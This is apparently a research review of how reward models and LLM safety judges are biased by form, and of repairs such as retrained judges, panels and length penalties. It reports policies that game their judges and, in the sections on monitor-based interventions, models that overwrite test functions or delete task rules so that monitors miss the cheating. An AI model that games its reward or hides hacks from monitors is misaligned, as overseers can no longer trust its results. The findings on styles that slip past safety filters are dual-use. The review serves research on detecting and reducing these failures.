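Newer reward models are still biased by length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the top one in a public ranking. For each school math problem, it compared a wrong answer with a short correct answer and with a long correct one. The oldest model was much more likely to choose the correct answer when it was long. The developers of several newer models had tried to remove this preference for length and overcorrected, so those models were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was long, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer instead.

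The models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and all five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with it in 24 to 63 percent of cases, even though each model was tested only on questions it otherwise got right.

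Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias from the model's internal activations. They averaged the activations over examples with a feature and over examples without it, took the difference as the direction that represents the feature, and subtracted that direction before the model computed its score. This reduced the biases about length and uncertainty, and in most models the bias about the order of answer options. It didn't work for the bias towards siding with the user, because that direction also carried information about which answers were right.

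When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to math problems, the link between length and score almost vanished, but average accuracy rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. A measurable bias toward certain forms doesn't always reduce accuracy much, at least when no policy is being trained to exploit it.

### Where the analogy holds and where it misleads

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that covers both reward models and LLM judges. The proxy correlates with the true reward on outputs from the starting policy, but optimisation then breaks the correlation and leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. For either kind of proxy, an accuracy test measures only the correlation before training.

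When an LLM judge's errors are spread over many prompts, the gold score rises and then falls, as it does in Gao and colleagues' curves. This happened with the medical policy trained against GPT-4o-mini. In such cases it makes sense to track the gold score and stop training at its peak.

The analogy is less helpful for choosing a remedy. With a reward model, a developer can collect new preferences on the policy's latest outputs and retrain. Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading the same total distance $d$ over $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final true reward, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant. A prompted judge usually isn't retrained, so its weaknesses remain for as long as the policy trains against it.

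None of these studies trained the same policy against both a reward model and a prompted judge with the same prompts and gold check, so the comparison relies on experiments that differ in many other ways.

The most serious difference is in the gold score. Gao and colleagues could treat their gold model as the truth because they had defined it that way, and they acknowledged that their experiment couldn't capture a gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. Developers who use a stronger LLM judge as the gold check often have to treat its verdict as the truth without that justification. In the reasoning-judge study, the gold judge accepted the policy's invented rules, so a plot like Gao and colleagues' would have shown no over-optimisation.

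## What goes wrong when such a judge is used as a safety filter?

A safety filter that responds to form will miss more harmful text in some styles than in others. Its measured catch rate therefore holds only for the mix of styles in the test, and much of the harmful text that gets through is in the style it handles worst. A model trained on the filtered text then learns from those misses. The filter can also reject harmless text because of how it is written.

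### Three uses of a safety judge

A judge can check a model's outputs before users see them, or it can filter the model's training data. A mistake in filtering the training data can affect every later answer instead of just one. Filtering mistakes are also hard to undo, because current methods for removing knowledge from a trained model often fail or damage other abilities.

Researchers also use judges to score safety tests. They send a model harmful requests, and the judge counts the harmful answers. Missed harm makes the model look safer than it is, while false alarms make it look more dangerous and make attacks on it look more effective.

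### A catch rate holds for one mix of styles

A developer tests a filter on 100 harmful texts, 90 in plain prose and 10 in one distinctive style. The filter catches 95 percent of the plain texts and 60 percent of the styled ones. The fractions in the table are averages.

| | Texts | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90 | 85.5 | 4.5 |
| Distinctive style | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 91.5 | 8.5 |

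The developer reports a catch rate of 91.5 percent. But the distinctive style, which accounts for a tenth of the harmful texts, accounts for 47 percent of those the filter misses. If $s$ is the share of harmful texts in that style, the catch rate is

$$0.95(1-s)+0.60\,s=0.95-0.35\,s$$

If every harmful text is written in that style, the share that gets through the filter rises from 8.5 to 40 percent, even though the filter hasn't changed.

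The mix of styles can change without anyone intending it, when a developer gives a chatbot a new personality, the filter starts checking a different model, or different people start using the product. Training that rewards a model for passing the filter pushes $s$ upwards, just as training pushed other policies towards phrases their judges accepted.

### The same answers in another style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) measured this effect on four open safety judges. Another language model rewrote each of 100 answers from a public benchmark, half harmful and half harmless, as a list, a news report and a story without changing its meaning. Human annotators labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels in 99 to 100 percent of cases. The table shows how many of the harmful answers each judge missed.

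| Judge | Original | List | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The largest increase was 24 percentage points, for the HarmBench classifier on stories. The sample is small, so this increase represents 12 of 50 answers, and WildGuard's represents only five answers.

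The sixfold increase in missed harm barely shows in WildGuard's overall accuracy, which fell only from 93 to 91 percent because the model also raised fewer false alarms on harmless stories. The HarmBench classifier and ShieldGemma also labeled more stories safe, both harmful and harmless ones. A stricter cut-off for stories might catch some of the missed harm, but it would also cause more false alarms.

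Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges which of two answers was safer. In one test, they paired each answer with a copy that differed only in opening with a stock apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. They measured bias as the share of verdicts for the apologetic copy minus the share for the original, which is zero for an unbiased judge. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology by at least 39 percentage points, and GPT-4 Turbo by up to 98. Cohere's Command R favoured the original by 49 points.

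Models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so a judge can agree with human labels partly by detecting apologies. The judges' agreement with humans ranged from 62 to 71 percent, but the researchers found that judges with higher agreement weren't necessarily more robust. Larger judges agreed with people more often than smaller ones, but they weren't consistently harder to sway.

The 98 percent figure comes from comparing nearly identical answers, where even a very slight preference can decide every verdict, so it doesn't measure the share of harmful texts that a filter would miss. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant therefore ran a more realistic test on 2,303 pairs of answers from different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's answers changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, which could easily reverse the ranking of two models in a safety test. Changing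 the order of the answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points, while longer wording with the same meaning had almost none.

### When the model, topic and method all change

These experiments changed one feature of form at a time. In real safety tests, a judge often has to score answers that come from models it was never validated on, cover different topics, and were produced by unusual prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges under these conditions. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels on four models' answers to 100 harmful requests, using five methods to elicit harmful answers. Annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

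Four safety judges then classified a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Many of their accuracy scores were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. For example, when the harmful requests were sent undisguised, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45 percent of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent of those from a larger Gemma model.

Moving the cut-off would not have helped much. On Llama's answers, the probability that a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on how the answers were elicited. Random scoring would give 0.5.

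The researchers' choice of answers makes these results look worse than a filter's everyday performance. To save on labelling, they kept only answers that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise as harmless. StrongREJECT had misjudged all the harmless answers that remained, so other judges with similar weaknesses were likely to misjudge them too. The annotators also rated how far the model complied, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a judge that uses another definition of harm will give different verdicts. The results therefore cover hard cases and can't be used to estimate how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

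They do show how often StrongREJECT raised a false alarm. The annotators found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or 22 percent. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

Repeated sampling is one reason for so many false alarms. One of the five methods generates up to 10,000 answers to a single request, and researchers usually count an attempt as successful if the judge flags any of them. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would flag about ten of 10,000 harmless answers, enough to count the attempt as a success. The same selection effect occurs in best-of-n sampling. In one comparison in the paper, the method that generates up to 10,000 answers had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

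### Some judges barely move

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) changed the style of answers but not their content. Depending on the judge, between almost none and about a fifth of the verdicts changed. Some judges in the earlier audits were also robust. LLaMA Guard 3 missed at most 4 percent of harmful answers in any style that Eiras and colleagues tested, and Cohere's Command R Plus was within two points of neutral on apologies.

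Therefore, only some judges have this weakness. But a judge can be robust to one feature and sensitive to another. Changing the order of two answers shifted Command R Plus's results by 13 points, and LLaMA Guard 3 wrongly flagged 18 percent of harmless stories, compared with 12 percent of the originals. A developer can't infer from someone else's audit that a different judge, or the same judge on different texts, is safe to use.

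Most of these judges are small open models or general models from 2024 and 2025. The audits don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### Asking the same judge again

A common precaution is to run the judge three times and take the majority verdict. If the judge misses a given text with probability $m$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the majority misses it with probability

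$$m^2(3-2m)$$

For $m=0.1$ this is 0.028, so voting removes almost three-quarters of the errors. For $m=0.8$ it is 0.896, so voting increases the errors. If the judge misses the text every time, $m=1$ and voting changes nothing.

In the example above, the filter missed four of the ten styled texts. If those four share a feature that the judge always misreads, a majority vote over three runs will miss the same four. If each styled text instead has an independent 40 percent chance of being missed on each run, the vote reduces the average number missed only from 4 to 3.5.

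The biases in these audits are mostly systematic. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated identical comparisons, no judge changed more than 5.7 percent of its verdicts, which is far too few to explain the preference for apologies. GPT-4 Turbo was the least stable judge and also favored apologies most strongly.

A developer can also repeat an error by using one judge for several jobs. Two filters that each independently miss 8.5 percent of harmful texts would together let through 0.7 percent, but running the same filter twice still lets through up to 8.5 percent. If that filter's judge also scores the safety test, it will count the answers it missed as safe, so the test won't reveal them. Using a different judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong for several types of request.

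### What a model learns from the texts that get through

The problem in the filter example gets worse when the surviving texts are used as training data. Suppose we add 1,000 harmless texts with the same mix of styles, 900 plain and 100 styled, and the filter keeps them all. Before filtering, about 9 percent of the texts in each style are harmful. Afterwards, 0.5 percent of the plain texts (4.5 of 904.5) and 3.8 percent of the styled ones (4 of 104) are harmful. The filter removes most of the harmful texts, but it also creates a link between style and harmful content that wasn't in the original data. A model trained on the filtered texts could learn that link, though none of the studies discussed here tested this.

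The effect can build up if developers repeatedly train a model on filtered text, have it write new text, and filter that text for the next round of training. Suppose each new model writes harmful text in the same mix of styles as the harmful text that passed the filter in the previous round.

| Round | Harmful texts in the distinctive style | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 91.5% |
| 2 | 47% | 78.5% |
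| 3 | 88% | 64.3% |
| 4 | 98% | 60.6% |

The amount of harmful text may still fall, because the filter removes more than half of it in each round. But the filter becomes less useful as more of the remaining harmful text is in the style it catches least often.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for a simple statistical model. Its verifier accepts a data point if it is close enough to the verifier's own prediction. Retraining on the accepted points can improve the model at first, because filtering reduces noise, but after many rounds the model's estimates converge to the verifier's, including its bias. A more selective verifier changes the speed of this process but not its end point. In experiments with small models, filtering brought large early gains. An image model that began with 500 handwritten digits kept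 improving over 40 rounds, while the same model without a filter deteriorated badly.

The damage done by a few missed texts depends on what they teach. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish by filtering out the Spanish stories. The filter's benefit shrank quickly when even a few slipped through. They varied how many stories the filter missed but not what those stories had in common, so the experiment can't show whether misses in one style do more damage than misses spread across styles.

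Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, found a similar pattern in image generators. They trained the same model on different data sets and had each version produce 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe images generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Raising the unsafe share of training images from 0 to 1.2 percent had a larger effect than raising it from 5 to 9.6 percent. A filter that cut the share from 9.6 to 1.2 percent would therefore remove seven-eighths of the unsafe images but only about three-fifths of their effect. On ordinary prompts, every version produced about 1 percent unsafe images, so a developer who tested only those prompts would see no difference.

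In the first row, "0%" means only that one automatic judge flagged none of the training images, and that judge may have missed unsafe ones. To test whether missed images explained the model's unsafe outputs, Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four judges flagged. The rate of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6 percent, so most of the remaining problem must have another source, such as the model's ability to combine harmless elements into an unsafe image.

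A high score on a test set also doesn't guarantee that a judge will filter real training data well. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic compared several classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A prompted judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

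On real data, the order reversed, and the small model worked better alone. It lowered the trained model's accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing gives 25, without a significant loss elsewhere. Adding the prompted judge as a second step made accuracy on those questions rise slightly instead of falling.

The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the test documents, which were all answers written by a language model. They also suggest that the definition of harm may be too subtle to put into a prompt. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't prove that the judge relied on form.

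An imperfect filter can still be worth using. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual words and word pieces works without perfect labels. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats gives lasting protection, but that filtering works less well against toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. The paper cites work in which models trained on data filtered for toxic or other harmful content were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. For that kind of harm, removing every harmful text might not be the right goal.

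### Harmless text that the filter rejects

False rejects can also depend on form. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example of two polite refusals with nearly the same meaning. A guard model, which is trained to act as a safety filter, gave one a safety score of 0.98. It gave the other, which contained the word "unsafe", a score of 0.41 and so classified it as harmful.

One study tested six guard models by rewording answers in several ways and counting how often at least one version changed the verdict. For answers that a model had confidently rated safe, ordinary rewording changed the verdict less than 1 percent of the time. Four unusual styles, including legal language and Shakespearean English, changed it between 6 and 49 percent of the time, depending on the model.

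These figures are probably too high, because some rewordings changed the meaning. The same small language model wrote the rewordings and checked them. In a separate test at its basic setting, people judged only 64 percent of the sentence pairs it accepted to be close in meaning. One rewording turned a statement that some people must return to their "national jurisdictions" into a more hostile demand that they go back to their own country.

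A low overall rate of false rejects can hide a high rate for one group of writers. If a filter wrongly rejects 1 percent of 900 harmless texts in plain language and 20 percent of 100 harmless texts in legal language, its overall rate is only 2.9 percent (29 of 1,000). If these texts are training data, the model is also trained on fewer harmless examples of legal writing.

The subject of a text can cause the same problem as its style. Anthropic built a classifier to detect conversations about developing nuclear weapons. On hundreds of artificial test prompts, it caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. In real use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which had brought nuclear weapons back into public discussion. A second step that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless. Anthropic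 says the classifier still worked well overall, but its false alarm rate of zero in the test depended on which harmless conversations the test included.

When missed harm could do great damage, developers may accept many false rejects. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98 percent of the hazardous text, but only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous. It removed more than 8 percent of the training data, including harmless text that made up more than 4 percent of the data.

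*DETER* (2026) filters out a fifth of its training data and also trains the model to do badly on the documents that look most like the unwanted subject. If a harmless document ends up among them, the model misses what it could have learned from the document and is also trained against it. The researchers did not vary the quality of their classifier, so they don't know how much such mistakes matter.

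## Which repairs work, and what do they leave open?

Several repairs work well against the errors they were designed for, but much less well against others. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has shown that one repair can handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the studies they reviewed tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

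### Retraining the judge on empty answers

Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. They picked 20,000 at random, had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution to each question, and kept only the first sentence, typically a statement that "we need to find" something, such as the mode, median and average. They labelled every fragment as wrong and fine-tuned two judges, called Master-RM, on the combined 180,000 examples. None of the ten strings in their audit appeared among the fragments.

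| Judge | Average false accepts | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Same model, 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Same model, fragments added (Master-RM 7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Master-RM 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, even though the model that labelled them accepted 66.8 percent of the empty answers. That model judged real responses well, and the examples were presumably almost all real responses, so its worst mistakes were rare in the small judge's training data. Adding the fragments removed most of the remaining errors and barely reduced ordinary accuracy. Master-RM 7B agreed with human verdicts at a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the version trained without fragments.

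Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu trained policies against their own judges, a harder test that Zhao and colleagues didn't run on Master-RM. Li's team searched for strings that a judge would accept and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false accepts fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that false accepts had caused on two datasets. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75 to 31 percent of the time.

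Retraining makes a judge less vulnerable to strings that someone has already thought of, and to similar ones. It takes 20,000 short generations and one fine-tuning run, plus another round whenever a new family of strings turns up. Fine-tuning alone does not protect a judge, since Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was easier to exploit than the original.

### Telling the judge to grade only content

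The simplest repair is to tell the judge in its prompt to ignore style and grade only content. The closest evidence suggests this may not work. Many of the judges that accepted empty answers, including Qwen3.6, had instructions to reject incomplete or nonsensical ones. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale revised their judge's prompt, but their policy still exploited the judge.

Changing the judge's input has a larger effect. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's average false accept rate fell from 12.8 to 0.7 percent on GSM8K and from 22.1 to 6.1 percent on MATH, although it still accepted one string on 22.2 percent of MATH problems. This change requires no extra compute, but it only suits tasks where the judge can compare two answers without the question.

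Changing what the judge has to do can help even more, as Zhou found when a judge had to write down its own answer first. Suppose such a judge really works independently and accepts a response only if the two answers match. It can then accept a wrong response only by making the same mistake, so

$$\text{false accept rate}\le 1-\text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

Zhou's judge solved about 93 percent of the problems, so if it worked independently, it should accept at most about 7 percent of wrong answers. When merely told to solve each problem before scoring, it accepted 71.9 percent of them, so it can't have been working independently. When Zhou used the independent version as the reward, the false accept rate stayed at zero throughout training.

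The method requires the judge to solve each question in full, though it can reuse one solution for every response to that question. The judge will also reject correct responses to problems it gets wrong. The method only works when answers can match exactly, so it doesn't help with essays or medical advice. The ceiling offers little protection on problems the judge rarely solves.

### Checkers that output a class

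Some checkers output only a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect". According to Gupta and Joshi, these checkers stayed robust in Huang and colleagues' tests, while simple patterns fooled checkers that wrote out their reasoning in up to 77.9 percent of cases. xVerify, which policies failed to exploit in two studies, is a label-only checker.

Their training probably protects them more than the short output does. All three 7-billion-parameter judges in the table above reply with only YES or NO and differ only in training, yet their average false accept rates range from 0.1 to 12.6 percent.

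More accurate checkers also improve the trained policy less than their accuracy suggests. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker, but a policy trained with it scored only 0.8 points higher. Using a model to recheck answers that rules reject increased training time by 25.7 percent in Huang and colleagues' hybrid and by 6 percent in a similar system called TinyV.

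All of these checkers need a reference answer. The closest equivalent for open-ended tasks is a reward model that outputs a number, and such models strongly reward features like bold text. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study of process reward models, which score each step of a solution. When researchers rephrased the responses of a policy trained against one of these models, 43 percent of the policy's gain in reward disappeared.

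### Panels of judges

A panel of judges that vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes, and language models tend to make the same ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation between two judges' errors, the panel is worth

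$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With no correlation, nine judges count as nine votes, and with perfect correlation they count as one. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9/4.13, or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items. In Kohli's simulation, nine equally accurate judges whose errors were independent reached about 94 percent. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and the simulation, even when they had access to the correct answers.

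The panel was barely better than its best member, which scored 71.8 percent, and on two other datasets it was worse than the best member by 2.5 and 6.5 points. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because the best judge differed between datasets and the average member scored only about 67.5 percent. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best still gains something from a vote. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a judge's "error" on these may be a reasonable reading. But the figure was also about two votes on RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses.

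*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also found that majority voting helped little because the judges' errors were correlated. Gupta and Joshi mention a method that models these correlations and that beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but nobody has tested it in training.

Training against a judge also makes panels less reliable. Zhou's strict panel of three let through an average of 65 percent of the trained policies' wrong answers over three training runs. In the run where it let through 55 percent, each judge alone accepted so many wrong answers that the panel would have let through 47 percent even if the judges' errors had been fully independent. Correlation between their errors added only 8 points, so the panel failed mainly because training had produced errors that each judge was likely to accept.

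No voting rule can repair this. If every judge accepts an answer, then any rule under which more votes never hurt an answer must accept it too, unless the rule rejects every answer. Zhou also trained a policy directly against the strict panel's verdict, which inflated an outside judge's approval even more. A nine-judge panel makes nine times as many calls as a single judge, and the money for those calls is better spent on a check that fails differently, such as running the code or having a model solve the problem without seeing the response.

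### Penalising one surface feature

If a judge favours long answers, a developer can subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward came from a reward model, minus a penalty:

$$\text{reward}=r-\lambda\cdot\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They tried $\lambda=0$, 4 and 8, with four runs each. At $\lambda=8$, an answer of 200 tokens loses 16 points.

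| | No penalty | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that the model's confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have counted the penalty as a success. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

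Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, in which suppressing one feature pushes the policy towards another. In their account, a length penalty discourages hedges because they take up words, and reward models already tend to score confident answers highly. This explanation is plausible, but the rise in confidence is small compared with the 15-point loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also leave the model less room to work something out. The experiment shows that the penalty did harm, but the reason is less clear. Nagori's formatting penalty, which made policies copy far more, is a similar case.

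### Why a fixed test cannot detect substitution

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of texts can reliably show whether a bias was removed or only relocated. They call the distribution of those texts the audit distribution. As an invented example, suppose a policy can write three types of answer.

| Type of answer | Score before length penalty | Score after | True quality |
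|---|---|---|---|
| Long, padded, correct | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Short, correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short, confident, wrong | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose $\beta=0.25$ and two policies start with different answer probabilities.

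| Starting mix (long / short correct / short wrong) | Quality when trained without length penalty | Quality when trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 50% / 40% / 10% | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The penalty nearly doubles the quality of the first policy's answers. It makes the second policy give confident wrong answers 64 percent of the time. The general proof follows the same steps:

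1. Fix the audit texts, the reward before and after the correction, and the true quality of every text. Any benchmark score is some calculation on these.
2. Change only the policy that training will start from. It plays no part in the audit, so every possible score stays the same.
3. The result of training does depend on the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting policies that lead to four different results: a clean success, a success that also shifts another feature, a relocated bias, and an overcorrection that lowers quality.
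4. Four different results share the same audit scores, so no calculation on those scores can tell them apart.

The proof holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every text. In the example, a good audit would reveal that the reward favours confident wrong answers, but not which policy will learn to write them. Auditing the starting policy's own outputs partly avoids the problem, because the test then includes the kinds of answers that policy tends to write. However, answers that are rare at the start may not appear in the sample.

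Scores based on rankings also fail to measure the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving the KL penalty.

Testing the optimised policy's outputs shows, almost by definition, whether a repair worked. The tester trains one policy with the correction and one without it, then compares their true quality and their other surface features. The repair worked if quality rises and no other feature changes, but if quality falls or stays level while confidence rises, the bias has shifted to confidence. This test requires an independent measure of quality, and it covers only the features the tester chooses to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth), with two or more starting policies. Selecting the best of $n$ answers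 can substitute for training and takes less compute.

They surveyed 30 published works on removing such biases, and none reported this evidence. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, though for two of those the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't track enough other features, and the remaining thirteen never measured the policy's true quality. The evidence for the 30 methods therefore can't rule out substitution, but it doesn't show that the methods fail.

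In one retest, a published correction cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole benchmark. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original length bias. An audit that relied on the benchmark-wide average would miss this problem, even though selection happens among answers to the same prompt.

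### Penalising what a monitor detects

A developer can also watch for reward hacking during training. A monitor, which may be another LLM judge, flags suspected hacks in the policy's outputs, and the training program lowers the reward for those outputs. This makes the monitor part of the reward, so the policy can learn to exploit the monitor's errors too.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that runs the tests. Their monitors included a 235-billion-parameter language model and a probe, a small classifier that reads Qwen3-4B's internal activations. Most runs still ended in reward hacking.

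The hacks also changed in form. Without a monitor, 5 percent of them had a block of explanation after the code, and 5 percent printed labelled test cases. With the LLM monitor, these shares rose to 29 and 21 percent. The monitor was slightly less accurate on hacks with these features, but the correlations were only around −0.03, so no single feature explains much of the evasion.

For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors that gave correct verdicts except for random errors. Those with 70 and 90 percent accuracy suppressed hacking as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. The random errors had no pattern for the policy to exploit, so honest attempts earned more reward than hacks. With the 90 percent monitor, the averages were about 1.25 and 0.8. This agrees with the earlier experiments on random and systematic errors in the reward itself.

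Wong and colleagues designed better monitors for two other tasks, and some of them reduced hacking to its level before training. Adding easier problems also reduced hacking, which is consistent with the studies in which policies exploited judges mainly on hard problems.

### Confining the hacks instead of penalising them

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a penalty that teaches undetected hacks. Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a target value and return a test along with its solution. It could cheat by returning a test that always passes, which the monitor detected every time, or by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, which the monitor never detected. With a penalty for detected hacks, the model stopped returning tests that always pass and the monitor would have reported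 no hacking, although the model deleted the rule in about 26 percent of its answers.

Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor to decide which parameters learn from an answer:

1. The developer freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons, called "retain" and "forget".
2. The policy writes answers with both sets switched on, and the monitor flags some of them.
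3. An unflagged answer updates both sets. A flagged answer updates only the forget set, with double weight.
4. In parallel, the retain set trains alone on separate tasks where cheating is impossible.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget set.

A hack earns the same reward whether or not the monitor flags it, so training doesn't reward hiding hacks from the monitor. During training, the model used the detected hack in up to 38 percent of its answers. After the researchers deleted the forget set, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The routing matters, because the model still hacked about 22 percent of the time when the researchers trained both sets on every answer and then deleted one.

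It is less clear why undetected hacks also did not appear. In this experiment, the detected hack already received a high reward, so the policy may have had no incentive to find others. That can't explain the result of a second experiment, in which Qwen3-32B learned from a fixed set of recorded coding sessions, many containing unflagged hacks. When prompted to cheat, the trained model did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30 percent for the untrained model. Without that prompt, GRAFT was not clearly better than most other methods, and each method was run only once.

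Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their experiments are limited to small models and simple monitors. The reinforcement learning runs used models of at most 8 billion parameters, rule-based monitors instead of LLM judges, and tasks chosen because penalties fail on them. GRAFT can fail if the policy produces only hacks, because the retain set then has no honest answers to learn from, or if the forget set learns only the detected hacks. It often taught the intended task less well than a penalty did. Its need for separate cheat-proof tasks may be its largest practical drawback. In six toy environments, the researchers replaced these tasks with penalised training on the original task. Without any such training, performance fell to near zero in two of the six.

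### What to test, and when

These results imply a test procedure with three stages.

Before training, the tester measures how the judge responds to edits of form and content, its $(S,R)$ profile. Most of the work is having people check the edits. Chen and colleagues needed three annotators for 478 pairs. An audit of empty answers takes less work. Trying 14 strings on 471 problems, as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* did, takes about 6,600 judge calls with very short inputs. Sampling 4,000 responses from the policy then shows which of these strings it already writes.

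The tester should then have the judge pick the best of several answers to each prompt and compare its picks with randomly chosen answers. With 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, this takes 8,000 responses and 8,000 judge calls, but the independent check has to cover only 1,000 answers. Anyone testing a correction to the judge has to run the comparison with and without the correction, and should also track features the correction doesn't target.

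A gold check has to run alongside the reward during training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), one judge's acceptance of answers to held-out problems rose from 57 to 91 percent, with no detectable gain in accuracy on the policy's most probable answers. How the check samples answers also matters. In two runs, accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 13 and 23 points, while accuracy on the most probable answers changed by only 0.4 and 3.5 points. The policies had mostly become more consistent, but with random samples alone, the gain would have looked like real learning.

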